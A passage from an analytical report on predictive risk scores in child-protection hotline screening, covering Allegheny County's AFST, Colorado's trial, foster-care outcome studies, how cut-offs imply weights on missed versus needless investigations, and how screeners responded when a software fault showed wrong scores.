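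Missed maltreatment also costs the public money. *Better Together?* uses a lower-bound estimate of $62,500 per maltreated child in 2020 dollars, which covers only special education, criminal justice and extra public spending on child health, not the child's suffering. The paper's calculation also assigns no monetary cost to the families investigated, which is reasonable for a trial in which the number of investigations stayed the same but not for a policy that would increase it.

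### What an investigation does to a family

*Better Together?* cites an estimate that about 37 percent of children in the United States are the subject of an investigation before they turn 18. Researchers put the share at more than half for Black children, according to ProPublica's *How Mandatory Reporting Punishes Poor Families* (2023). Agencies accepted about two million reports in 2024, so if just one in five of the resulting visits were needless, there would be about 400,000 needless visits a year.

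Parents know that an investigation can end with the removal of their child. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* says that this implied threat can cause stress and make families distrust institutions. Some may then avoid doctors, schools and treatment programmes, whose staff must report suspected abuse. A critic of mandatory reporting told ProPublica there is strong evidence that it endangers children by making parents afraid to seek help. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because clinics have no record of why a parent never came.

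Interviews and home visits also take time, and a parent paid by the hour can lose wages for each one. Being listed on the state registry can harm a parent more, but the AFST scores General Protective Services reports, and an investigation of one of these can't put anyone on the registry. They made up 79 percent of Allegheny County's reports in 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

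A report can harm a family even if the agency screens it out. The agency still creates a file when a report doesn't meet its criteria, and can use the information against the parent if someone reports the family again, according to Kentucky Youth Advocates' *Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools* (2025). The screened-out report can also raise the family's next risk score.

A visit may also protect a child even when the investigator does not substantiate the report. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* compares children just above and just below a threshold above which reports are investigated by default, as under Allegheny's high-risk rule. The two groups should be nearly identical, except that those above the threshold are more likely to be investigated. The children just above it had fewer injuries and more preventive medical care in the two months after the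 report.

Rodger Williams, who writes for homeschooling families, quotes a passage from the research that puts the fall in injuries at 6 percentage points. The researchers suggest that parents may take more care of their children while the agency is watching. Williams concludes that an investigation, whenever it takes place, protects a child for about two months out of a year of abuse. His conclusion goes further than the evidence, which shows an effect in the first two months but doesn't establish that abuse resumes afterwards. Still, two months of fewer injuries is a smaller benefit than "keeping a child safe" suggests.

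Needless visits also take investigators away from other children. In one Kentucky case, a mother let her two-year-old drink drug-contaminated water, which nearly killed the child, and the agency's worker did not visit the home until three months later. In another, the county had three investigators instead of eight, and the caseworker had 60 to 65 cases. Extra visits in a county like that would delay visits to children already known to be in danger.

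### When an investigation ends in removal

Nearly 5 percent of Kentucky's investigations lead to the removal of a child, according to a report by the Kentucky Legislature. Comparing those children with children who stayed at home does not reliably show whether removal left them better off. Helénsdotter, an economist, points out in a research brief that children whom courts take into care were on average more disadvantaged beforehand, so they would probably do worse later in life whatever the court decided.

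Several researchers have got around this problem by using the luck of who handles a case, as studies of bail do with judges. In Illinois, agencies assign investigators to families in rotation, and some investigators are quicker than others to remove a child. The effect of removal is

$$\text{effect of removal}=\frac{\bar Y_{\text{strict}}-\bar Y_{\text{lenient}}}{R_{\text{strict}}-R_{\text{lenient}}}$$

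where *Ȳ* is the average outcome among the children assigned to strict or lenient investigators, and *R* is the share of those children removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict investigators remove 12 percent of children and lenient ones 8 percent, and that 21 and 20 percent of the children are later arrested. The difference of 1 percentage point in arrests comes from a difference of 4 points in removals, so removal raises the chance of arrest by 25 points.

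This estimate applies only to borderline children, whom strict investigators would remove and lenient ones would not. It does not cover a baby with broken ribs whom every investigator would remove. It is also sensitive to chance, because the division multiplies any random difference in arrests by 25. And it assumes that strict investigators affect children only by removing them more often, which would be wrong if, for example, they also refer more families to treatment.

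| Study | Place and design | Result for borderline children |
|---|---|---|
| Doyle | Illinois, investigators assigned in rotation | Tended to do better at home, especially older children |
| Baron and Gross | Michigan, investigators assigned almost at random | Foster care improved safety and education |
| Helénsdotter | Sweden, judges assigned almost at random | Removal raised mortality, mainly through suicide |

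*Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (Doyle, 2007) examined delinquency, teenage motherhood and employment among children who were 5 to 15 when investigators visited. Among children whose placement was a close call, those who went into foster care had more delinquency and worse employment outcomes. Doyle urged caution about some of his estimates because they were so large, which is a known risk of this method.

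Baron and Gross, in *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (2020; published in a journal in 2022), used the same approach in Michigan and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The children's gains appeared after they had left foster care, when most had gone back to their birth parents, and the researchers think changes the parents had made were an important reason. They estimate that 6 percent of US children enter foster care by age 18.

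In Sweden, courts decide whether to remove a child, and *Surviving Childhood* (Helénsdotter, 2025) used differences between judges to estimate the effects of removal. Helénsdotter transcribed court documents and linked them to national registers, which gave her 26,579 observations. Removal greatly increased mortality among borderline children, and most of the additional deaths were suicides while the child was still in care. In a University of Gothenburg announcement, *Research finds increased risk of suicide and crime after court-ordered child removal* (2024), she warns that this is not a reason to stop court-ordered care and that voluntary placements may have very different results.

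NCCPR, which campaigns against removals, cites Swedish research on comparably maltreated young people in which more than 8 percent of those taken from home had died by age 20, compared with less than 2 percent of those who stayed. It also cites a review in which nine of eleven studies found more offending after foster care. That count is weak evidence, because any study that simply compared removed children with others would have the problem Helénsdotter describes.

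The three results can all be right. Each describes only the children about whom officials in one place disagree, and those borderline children will be safer at home where officials remove children readily than where they remove them only in emergencies. Borderline children in Illinois may have had less to gain from leaving home than those in Michigan. The studies also measured different outcomes. A child in foster care could be safer from a violent parent and still be more likely to be arrested as a teenager.

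The quality and type of care also matter. Stockholm University's *Early and Improved Healthcare Interventions for Youth Reduce Crime*, on a review by the economist Matthew Lindquist, says that better care reduces later crime, that foster homes are preferable to institutions, and that early help for families at home works best. Michigan's stays were mostly temporary, while the Swedish deaths happened during placements, so how long children stay in care may explain part of the difference. None of the three studies can separate these explanations, because each covers a single system.

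When a hotline risk score prompts an extra investigation, these studies apply if the investigator finds a doubtful case, but not if the investigator finds, for example, a starving child, whose removal isn't borderline. Nobody can tell in advance how many cases of each kind a lower screening threshold would produce.

### What counts as a false positive

If a false positive is an investigation that doesn't lead to removal, about 95 of every 100 investigations in Kentucky are false positives. The share is lower if a false positive is an investigation that doesn't lead to substantiation. Kentucky identified 14,505 victims from 44,353 accepted reports in 2024, so about two thirds of the reports, or somewhat more, led to no identified victim.

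For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 parents and social workers about fairness. The paper defines a false positive in a third way, as a child who is truly at low risk of maltreatment but whom the model calls high-risk. This is closer to what people mean by a mistake. Suppose a model flags 100 children as high-risk, each of whom has a 40 percent risk of removal, and 60 of them stay at home. A count based on removals would record 60 false positives, although the model was right about every child's risk. But nobody can observe a child's true risk, so an agency can't count errors by this definition.

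Parents might prefer a fourth definition, in which a visit is needless if it did not help the family. The table applies all four definitions to invented families.

| What happened | No removal | No substantiation | Low true risk | Visit did no good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The children are safe but the fridge is empty, and the investigator arranges food aid | False positive | False positive | False positive | Not one |
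| A father beats his son, who denies it, and the investigator closes the case | False positive | False positive | Not one | False positive |
| A mother leaves her nine-year-old alone for one night shift, and a registry listing costs her a job | False positive | Not one | False positive | False positive |
| A caseworker removes a baby over bruises that doctors later trace to a blood disorder | Not one | False positive | False positive | False positive |

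The baby's case is the worst mistake in the table, yet it counts as a success for a model that predicts removal. The boy's case shows why an unsubstantiated report may still have been true. Investigators often depend on what a frightened child will say, and they may not find the evidence the legal standard requires in one visit. A count of needless investigations based on substantiation would also include every family on an informal track, whatever the worker saw.

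The number of false negatives also depends on the definition. In Allegheny's data, a child who was screened out and later removed from home counts as a false negative, even if the danger began after the call, but a child who was screened out, beaten for years and never reported again is not counted.

### Does one death outweigh any number of visits?

The simplest argument for investigating more reports is that death, unlike a visit, is permanent. If preventing one death justifies any number of needless visits, an agency should investigate whenever there is doubt. This argument assumes that some children in closed reports die preventable deaths, that visits would prevent those deaths, and that a needless visit never causes a death.

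Deaths after a closed report are rare. Kentucky screened out about 46,900 reports in 2024, and the panel's 63 questionable cases come from roughly the same period. That is about one death or near-death for every 740 closed reports. The panel doesn't say how many of the 63 children died. If the share was the same as in all its cases, about 18 did, or one for every 2,600 closed reports. These figures are rough, since some of the reports came from earlier years and one child may have had several.

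The 10 deaths and near-deaths that followed closed reports in Allegheny occurred over nearly five years. Screeners there closed more than 36,000 child records in a little over four of those years, or fewer than one death or near-death per 3,600 records. The rate differs from Kentucky's partly because it is calculated per child record instead of per report.

It is less certain whether a visit would have saved these children. In Kentucky, 156 of the 248 children came from families the agency already knew, and in at least 93 of those cases the panel recorded no questionable screening decision. Contact with the agency hadn't been enough to protect them. Five-month-old Scarlett, for example, died in May 2022 while sharing a bed with relatives. The agency had screened out an earlier report about the household, but a caseworker did visit a month before she died and judged her sleeping arrangements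 appropriate.

An investigator could also easily fail to anticipate some of the deaths. Eleven children in the panel's cases died after exposure to a dangerous or illicit substance, and nine died from firearm injuries. A visit might lead a parent to lock up drugs or a gun, but only if the investigator asks about them.

The next table shows how many extra visits it would take to prevent one death in Kentucky, depending on how often a visit works. The last column assumes that an agency uses a risk score to choose the riskiest quarter of closed reports and that this quarter contains half of the deaths. The first AFST did about this well for deaths and near-deaths.

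| Deaths that a visit would prevent | Visits per prevented death, all closed reports | Visits per prevented death, riskiest quarter only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,600 | 1,300 |
| One in four | 10,300 | 5,100 |
| One in ten | 25,600 | 12,800 |

A score could halve the number of visits, which is a real gain, but thousands would still be needed under any realistic assumption about what a visit achieves.

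Supporters of more investigation can answer that deaths alone are the wrong thing to count. Including near-deaths would cut the figures in the table by about 70 percent. If investigations reduced the risk of injury by 6 percentage points for every family, 1,000 visits would also spare about 60 children an injury in the following two months. The true number would be lower, because that estimate comes from families near a high-risk threshold and most closed reports concern families at less risk. But even a third of that number would be 20 children, and many people would accept 1,000 unwelcome visits to prevent those injuries, especially if the visitor offered help instead of making an accusation.

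Critics can answer that needless visits also cause deaths. Investigators in an overloaded county reach other children later, and frightened parents may keep a sick child away from a doctor. Extra investigations also lead to more removals. At Kentucky's rate of nearly 5 percent, 2,600 visits would lead to about 130. Families whom screeners turned away are probably at lower risk, and at an assumed rate of 1 percent, 26 children would be removed. If all 26 were borderline cases and the Swedish mortality figures that NCCPR cites applied to them, one or two would die by age 20 who would have survived at home.

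That calculation is as favourable to the critics as possible. The Swedish deaths were mainly suicides among children in court-ordered care, which makes them a poor guide to what happens to a removed toddler in Kentucky. The Michigan study found that foster care made children in borderline cases safer. Some of the 26 would also be in serious danger at home. Even so, removal may cause some deaths, so a supporter can't win the argument by giving a child's life infinite weight.

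Giving a child's life infinite weight would also justify more than supporters are likely to want. In 92 of Kentucky's 248 cases, the agency had no earlier history with the family. If any number of visits were worth one life, the state should also inspect homes that nobody has ever reported, and keep inspecting them. Almost nobody proposes this, which suggests that even people who make the argument think a needless visit does some harm. But a critic who would refuse 1,300 visits to save one child has to explain why each visit does so much harm. Choosing a cut-off for a risk score sets a ratio between the harm of a missed child and the harm of a needless visit, whether or not the agency writes it down.

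## Where to set the cut-off and what it triggers

An agency that uses a risk score in its decisions has to choose the score at which the decision changes. Decision theory offers a simple rule for setting this cut-off from the relative harm of missing a child and making a needless visit. An agency that already has a cut-off can apply the rule in reverse to see how it is weighing those two mistakes.

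### From two costs to a cut-off

Suppose a child has a probability *p* of the outcome. Let C_FP be the cost of a needless investigation (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed child (a false negative). If the agency investigates, it has made a mistake only if the outcome would not have occurred, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it closes the report, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Investigating is the cheaper choice when

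$$(1-p)\,C_{FP}<p\,C_{FN}\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The cut-off depends only on how bad a missed child is relative to a needless visit, so neither needs a dollar value. If a missed child is as bad as one needless visit, the agency should investigate reports with a predicted risk above 50 percent. If it is as bad as nine, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, and if it is as bad as 99, the cut-off is 1 percent.

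Rearranging the rule gives the ratio behind any cut-off, (1 − *p*)/*p*. The county in *Better Together?* showed its teams a 14 percent probability of removal for a score of 15 and 48 percent for a score of 20. It set no cut-off at either score, but a county that investigated only from 15 upwards would treat a missed removal as about 6 times as bad as a needless investigation (0.86/0.14). A county that investigated only at 20 would treat the two as about equally bad (0.52/0.48), which few people would defend if asked directly.

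This works only if the probabilities are right, and Colorado's were probably too high. If the true risks were half those on the screen, a cut-off at 15 would make one missed removal equivalent to 13 needless visits, and a cut-off at 20 would make it equivalent to about three. The agency would send out investigators more often than it intended. The rule also counts every missed child equally, whether the child is a baby with a fracture or a truant 16-year-old. An agency that disagrees needs different cut-offs for different children.

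### What the next hundred visits achieve

This table uses the earlier illustration of 1,000 investigated children, 100 of whom later enter foster care, to show the benefits and drawbacks of lowering the cut-off. Each row counts only the children the agency adds at that step.

| Children added | Enter foster care | Do not | Worth adding if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 percent (50) | 20 | 30 | 1.5 needless visits |
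| Next 5 percent (50) | 13 | 37 | 2.8 needless visits |
| Next 10 percent (100) | 18 | 82 | 4.6 needless visits |
| Remaining 80 percent (800) | 49 | 751 | 15.3 needless visits |

Widening the flagged group from the top 10 to the top 20 percent adds 18 true flags and 82 false ones, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a needless investigation. An agency that considers a miss four times as bad should flag only the top 10 percent, while one that considers it six times as bad should flag the top 20 percent.

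The average for the whole flagged group can make a cut-off look acceptable when it is too low. Of the top 200 children, 51 enter foster care and 149 do not, or 2.9 false flags for each true one. An agency that considers one miss as bad as three needless visits might therefore flag all 200, even though the ratio is above three among the second 100 and lower among the first 100.

The choice of outcome matters at least as much as the choice of ratio. According to the Kentucky figures, preventing one death takes thousands of extra visits, so a ratio that seems generous for removals would be far too low for deaths.

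### Allegheny's two defaults

The AFST attaches a consequence to the score only at the two ends of the scale. The rules that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published for the tool's second version were these:

| | Condition | Default | What the screener sees | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High-risk protocol** | Highest score above 17, and a child aged 16 or under | Investigate, unless a supervisor overrides this and documents why | A high-risk label | 24% |
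| **Low-risk protocol** | Highest score below 11, and every child 12 or older | Close the report | A low-risk label and "recommended screen out" | 4% |
| **All other reports** | | None | The score, on a bar from green to red | 72% |

The sources disagree on what staff must do to investigate a low-risk report. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says in its answers to common questions that they must override the default. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) says that they don't need a supervisor's approval. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan are two of the AFST's developers.

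The software's recommendation depends partly on the children's ages. If a 14-year-old boy is the only child on a report and scores 6, the software recommends closing it. If he has a one-year-old sister and the highest score is still 6, the screener sees the score but no recommendation. The age conditions help explain why the low-risk protocol covers so few reports.

The screener decides whether to send a report that scores 17 to an investigator, but a report that scores 18 or higher goes to one by default. The screener isn't shown the number for these higher scores, so can't tell an 18 from a 20. The difference matters, since about 55 percent of the children who scored 20 in the test data entered foster care.

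The published test results give a rough idea of the ratio behind these rules, meaning how many times worse a missed removal is than a needless visit. A child entered foster care in 48 percent of the reports that the high-risk protocol flagged and in 13 percent of those it did not. The risk at the cut-off must lie between the two, so if that is the point where an investigation becomes worthwhile, the ratio is between one and seven. Among reports under the low-risk protocol, 7.6 percent led to a removal, so closing them makes sense only if the ratio is below about 12. A county that put the ratio anywhere from 7 to 12 could defend both defaults.

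The cost rule on its own puts every family above or below the cut-off, with no middle group. The case for adding one is that the score leaves out most of what the caller said. Suppose missing a child is as bad as making nine unnecessary visits, so the cut-off is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. A family with a 2 percent risk has odds of 1 to 49, and details from the call would have to raise those odds more than fivefold to justify a visit. A family with a 40 percent risk has odds of 2 to 3, and the details would have to cut those odds to a sixth to justify closing the report. For a family near 10 percent, a small detail could change the decision.

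So it is reasonable to set a default decision where only strong information should change it, and no default where ordinary information could. It is harder to say whether the middle group should hold 72 percent of reports, because that depends on how much a screener learns from a typical call beyond what is in the records.

### Who chose the numbers

Allegheny County, rather than the developers, set the cut-off. According to its Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), the county designed the first version's "mandatory screen-in" rule to capture as many children in Act 33 cases (deaths and near-deaths) as possible, because these cases were its leaders' greatest priority.

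The mandatory group held about half of the cases of death or near-death but only about a quarter of all reports. The goal of capturing as many of these cases as possible can't by itself set a cut-off, since a larger group would always capture more. Something else, perhaps workload, must have limited the group's size. The death or near-death came more than 50 days after the call in only about 15 percent of the reports about these children. The developers used these cases as a sign of a high-risk family, and did not suggest that an investigation would have prevented them.

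The developers also compared the model with fixed rules that the county could have used instead. One rule would flag any report on which someone had been the subject of at least two reports in the past year. It covered 21 percent of reports, and children entered foster care within two years in 15 percent of those. In the 21 percent of reports that the model ranked riskiest, the figure was 27 percent. A rule based on a child under seven and one earlier report in the past year compared even less well with the model, at 14 percent against 31 percent.

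The advantage may be somewhat overstated, because the developers later found mistakes in their 2017 testing. A parent can also understand a fixed rule, a benefit these figures don't capture. But a fixed rule is harder to adjust in small steps. The county can raise a score cut-off from 17 to 18 if it has too many cases, whereas it can't easily make "two reports in the past year" slightly stricter.

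In November 2018 the county dropped the word "mandatory", which had never been accurate because supervisors could also override the rule it described. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services calls the defaults "nudges" and says it chose them because it was concerned the score would otherwise have too much power. By April 2019 it was concerned that the score had too little influence, since the nudges had only slightly increased agreement with the model. It was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores.

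The county then widened the low-risk protocol. From October 2019, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, it covered reports with a highest score of 12 or less and no child aged six or younger. A household with a 14-year-old, an eight-year-old and a score of 11 would have had no recommendation in September but a recommendation to close in November. Rittenhouse and colleagues' main text and the county's documents put the earlier limit at less than 11, but Rittenhouse and colleagues give it as "less than 10" in a note.

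The county was also considering new uses for the same score. It could help managers decide how quickly to respond to a report and whom to send, help pick cases for quality reviews, be shared with investigators' supervisors, or replace the risk assessment that the state requires. Each use would need its own cut-off, because mistakes would do different amounts of harm. Reviewing a file that turns out to be in order takes some of an employee's time but does not affect the family, so the cut-off for a review should be much lower than the one for an investigation.

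### Scores without a cut-off

Colorado's counties show their teams a score and leave the decision to them. This avoids a sudden change in response between scores of 17 and 18, and lets a team weigh the score against what the caller said. But each team then decides for itself, usually without stating it, how many needless visits are as bad as one missed child. Suppose a report has a 14 percent risk. A team that answers four would want at least a 20 percent risk before visiting, so it would close the report. A team that answers nine would want at least 10 percent, so it would send someone. Both teams have read the score correctly, but whether the family gets a visit depends on which team met that day.

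A default sets the agency's decision in advance, and anyone who departs from it has to explain why. The default seems to have had an effect in Allegheny. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared reports before and after the county introduced the AFST, and found that the tool raised the investigation rate mainly for the highest scores, where the default applies. They warn that a tool that only informs staff may work differently.

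In the Colorado trial reported in *Better Together?*, workers who had the score aimed more investigations at children at greater risk of harm, whatever the score was. The score seems to have worked less as a cut-off than as a prompt to look harder at everything else. The two places also differ in their families, laws and staff, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the default.

Rittenhouse and colleagues use the logic of the cost rule to judge the default, though without putting a number on either cost. After the AFST was introduced, screeners closed fewer high-risk reports in which a child then entered foster care within six months. More investigations of high-risk families ended without a removal, and fewer investigations of lower-risk families did. They argue that children would be worse off overall only if the extra needless visits to high-risk families did more harm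 than the two improvements did good. They think this unlikely, partly because a high-risk family may get useful services even when no child is removed. The argument is persuasive if removal is a good sign of danger. A critic who believes that many removals are mistakes would not count the drop in closed reports followed by foster care as an improvement.

### When the number of investigators sets the cut-off

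Many agencies can't set a cut-off by weighing the harm of missed cases against the harm of unnecessary investigations, because they have a fixed number of investigators. If an agency can make 200 visits, it makes sense to rank the reports by score and investigate the top 200. The cut-off is then the score of the 200th report.

When an agency investigates as many reports as its budget allows, the budget determines how many needless visits it implicitly treats as being as bad as one missed removal. In the illustration of 1,000 children, the lowest-risk child in the top 200 has a risk of about 15 percent, which implies a ratio of 5.6 needless visits to one missed removal. If half the investigators leave, the agency can reach only the top 100. The lowest-risk child in that group has a risk of about 22 percent, so the implied ratio falls to 3.5, even though nobody at the agency has decided that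 a missed removal matters less.

Allegheny's high-risk protocol sets no limit on the number of visits, so the investigations it triggers take time from investigators' other work. The county received 11,751 General Protective Services reports in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Investigating 24 percent of them by default would mean about 2,800 investigations a year. While the first version was in use, screeners investigated about 41 of every 100 such reports. If supervisors had followed every default without hiring anyone, 24 of those 41 investigations would have gone to the top group, leaving 17 for the other 76 reports, including all those in which the caller described something alarming about a family with little history.

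Programmes that offer help can also run short of places. Veale (2019), in *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project*, reviewed the county's plans for what became Hello Baby, its early-support programme for newborns' families. Families would need a score of at least 15 to qualify for any targeted service, and those scoring 20 would get a different programme. The county planned to offer this support to 240 families a year at a hospital with about 6,000 annual births.

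A false positive in such a programme is an offer that a mother didn't need and can decline, so by the cost rule the cut-off should be very low. But 240 places cover only 4 percent of births. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, point out that maltreatment is uncommon even among families who meet the usual criteria for intensive home visits. A programme therefore has to serve a great many of them to prevent enough maltreatment for the effect to be detectable. When places are limited, a better ranking lets each one prevent more maltreatment.

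Veale objected to making the score the only way to qualify for help, because a family that had just moved to the county would have no records and would be excluded however great its need. He recommended at least one other route, based on the judgment of health workers. Hotline screeners already provide such a route to an investigation, as long as the high-risk cases leave enough investigators free.

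### The same score can come to mean a different risk

The cost rule requires a probability, but the AFST's score is a rank. That rank can stay the same even when the danger, or the agency's response to it, changes.

If an agency investigates the 24 percent of each year's reports with the highest risk scores, its number of visits rises with the number of reports, even when no more children are in danger. With 10,000 reports, it makes 2,400 visits. If the state then requires more people to report, and 2,000 extra calls come in about trivial matters, it makes 2,880.

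Allegheny avoids this by ranking new children against past ones, so a surge in low-risk calls would lower the share it flags. A different weakness of fixed thresholds is that families' records, and therefore their scores, may stay the same even if caseworkers and judges become less willing to remove children.

There are signs that this happened. Figures in Rittenhouse and colleagues imply that a child entered foster care within three months of about 6.3 percent of General Protective Services reports from 2010 to 2014, and about 4.7 percent from 2015 to September 2019. In the first version's records, the yearly mean of the highest score on each report barely changed, staying between 13.0 and 13.5 from 2010 to 2016, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two sets of figures overlap for only some of those years and the first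 version also predicted re-reports.

If the risk at a cut-off fell by the same proportion, a family once at 30 percent would now be at about 22 percent. The default would still be to send an investigator. But the county would now be treating a missed removal as being as bad as 3.5 needless visits, up from 2.3, and nobody looking at the screen would know. An agency can catch this without much difficulty by checking each year how many children at each score enter foster care, and reconsidering the cut-off when the figures change.

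### Highest risk or most to gain

The cost rule assumes that a visit to a child in danger ends the danger. Critics of targeting by risk object that some of the children at highest risk may be those whom an investigation helps least. If *r*₀ is the risk of the outcome when the agency closes the report, and *r*₁ is the risk when it investigates, a visit is worth making when

$$(r_0-r_1)\times\text{cost of the outcome}>\text{cost of the visit}$$

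In the earlier three-family example, the teenager had a higher risk of another report than the toddler if nobody visited, but a visit lowered the teenager's risk by 2 percentage points and the toddler's by 20. If preventing another report is worth ten visits, visiting the toddler is worthwhile because the expected benefit is equivalent to 2 visits (0.20 × 10), while visiting the teenager is not because the benefit is equivalent to 0.2 visits (0.02 × 10). An agency that ranked the two by risk would visit the teenager first.

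The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that staff followed the high-risk protocol in only about 61 percent of cases. One reason it gives is that many of the children were older, with allegations that did not seem to screeners like abuse or neglect. Hospital data confirmed that these young people faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. The score was therefore accurate about the risk, but the screeners may still have been right that a child protection investigation was the wrong response. The county concluded that it should find a way to direct these young people to more suitable services.

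One good reply from supporters of ranking by risk is that a family's risk limits how much a visit can help. A visit can't lower a 2 percent risk by more than 2 percentage points, so an agency that skips the families at lowest risk gives up little, however effective its investigators are. This supports the low-risk protocol better than the high-risk one, since a high risk leaves room for a large benefit but doesn't guarantee it. It also applies only loosely to the AFST, which estimates the chance of removal after an investigation, not the chance of harm without one.

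Evidence from the cut-off itself also counts against the idea that visits do nothing for teenagers. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* found fewer injuries among children with scores just above the default threshold, and the reduction was similar for younger and older children. The researchers attribute it to the investigations themselves, not to removals. They also found that investigations made it more likely that a parent went to jail, which may protect some children but does serious harm to others.

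These results show that visits did some good for families near the cut-off, but not whether the same visits would have helped families with a score of 12 more, or families with a score of 20 less. To rank families by how much a visit would help them, an agency would need such estimates at many scores and for many kinds of family. To get them, it would have to vary who gets a visit across the whole scale, including among families whom screeners would never willingly leave unvisited.

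An agency can address part of the objection without those estimates by changing what the score triggers. For the newborns' programme, Veale urged the county to pledge to use the score only to offer voluntary help, never to start an investigation. He conceded that even voluntary services bring a family into closer contact with people who might report it. For a 16-year-old with a score of 20, the default could be a call from a youth mental health team. A mistaken call would harm the family much less than an investigation, so the county could make these calls at a lower score.

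## How screeners use, question and override the score

Researchers in Allegheny County and Colorado have compared decisions with scores, interviewed staff and transcribed their discussions to find out how often a score changes a decision.

### Following a wrong score and ignoring a right one

Screeners can misuse a score by following it when the call or the records show that it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias, or by disregarding it when it is right, known as algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides automation bias into errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a screener closes a report about a child in danger because the score is low. In an error of commission, a screener sends an investigator because the score is high, although nothing else about the report justifies a visit.

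An override alone isn't evidence of either failure. The first AFST used no information from the call, so a screener who closed a report with a score of 19 may have had good reasons. To detect aversion, researchers can calculate scores for reports made before the tool existed, then check whether decisions followed the scores more closely once staff could see them. If they didn't, staff are ignoring the tool, which is a mistake only if following it would have led to better decisions.

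To detect automation bias, researchers need reports for which screeners saw a wrong score. If decisions follow the displayed score rather than the correct one, staff are relying on the tool too much. The cleanest experiment would show screeners false scores at random, but nobody could justify doing that with real children. A fault in Allegheny's software accidentally created similar conditions.

### When Allegheny's screen showed the wrong number

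The first AFST looked up each family's records at the time of the call, and some look-ups wrongly returned zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mother has four earlier reports but the look-up finds none, so the screen shows a score of 9 instead of 17. The screener could still open the file and see all four reports. A less serious cause of mismatches was that records changed later, for example when staff identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator.

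De-Arteaga and her co-authors compared the scores that screeners saw between August 2016 and December 2017 with the scores the model should have produced. A longer paper with the same main title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, covers the same period with more careful statistics. Both exclude reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, which left 10,946 reports in the longer paper.

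| Score on the screen | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

Most errors were small, and only about 10 percent of cases were off by more than five points. But the tool was supposed to flag a report for mandatory investigation if a child's removal score was 18 or more, so even a small error near that cut-off could change whether a report was flagged. Of the 2,849 reports that should have had the flag, 1,958 did not. A further 41 reports were flagged by mistake.

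Screeners took the tool into account. According to Fogliato and colleagues, the investigation rate for reports that should have had the flag rose from 65 to 77 percent after the tool was introduced, while the rate for other reports fell from 61 to 49 percent. No similar change occurred between 2015 and the first half of 2016, so a long-term trend is unlikely to explain the shift.

Screeners also did not simply follow the displayed score. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15. Screeners investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the rest. The county then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families. There was no comparable difference when the displayed score was too high, except among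 the highest scores.

The results for the flag are less clear. Screeners investigated 66 percent of all flagged reports and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake, overriding the flag in the rest. If the mistaken group was about as small as the 41 reports in the longer paper, the 57 percent has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way, and the difference could be chance.

Fogliato and colleagues instead compared mistakenly flagged reports with similar reports that had no flag. Screeners seemed more likely to investigate the flagged reports, and the county seemed less likely to offer those families services afterwards. The researchers see a hint of automation bias, though the numbers are again too small to be sure. The two comparisons are compatible, because screeners may have resisted mistaken flags more often than correct ones and still investigated more of these families than they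 would have without the flag.

The fault did not affect families at random. A look-up that wrongly returns zero can only erase history that a family has, so the families whose scores were too low probably had longer records than other families with the same displayed score. Even screeners who never looked at the score would have investigated those families more often. The comparison therefore shows that screeners used other information, but not that they noticed the score was wrong. The later decision to open a case doesn't settle this either, because caseworkers made it without seeing the score but could see the same long history.

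Screeners investigated reports that should have had the flag at about the same rate whether or not it appeared. More than two thirds of those reports never showed the flag, so it can't be the main reason their investigation rate rose to 77 percent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the displayed scores were still fairly high, and that having the tool may have made screeners pay more attention to family history in general. If so, some of the effect attributed to Allegheny's default may come from the score or from a change in screeners' habits.

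The researchers point out that conditions in Allegheny made errors easier to catch. Screeners had the correct records on another screen, and many had learned the job before the tool arrived. Newer staff might rely on the score more.

### What Allegheny's staff know and want to know

About five years after the AFST was introduced, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours at the hotline office observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). Four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool.

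Most staff knew very little about how the tool worked. They remembered being shown how to run it, but few recalled anyone telling them which records it used or how it weighted them. The county publishes a good deal about the model but deliberately told staff little, because it worried they might enter information selectively to get the score they wanted.

The staff tried to work out for themselves how the tool scored reports. Screeners bet on what the next score would be. Some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person's history mattered. Their conclusions were partly accurate.

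| What staff thought raised the score | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Many earlier reports | Raised the score |
| Contact with public services | Counted juvenile probation and some behavioural health records, but no longer counted welfare benefits |
| More people on the report | More parents or alleged perpetrators raised the score, but more children lowered it |
| A young child | Generally raised the score |

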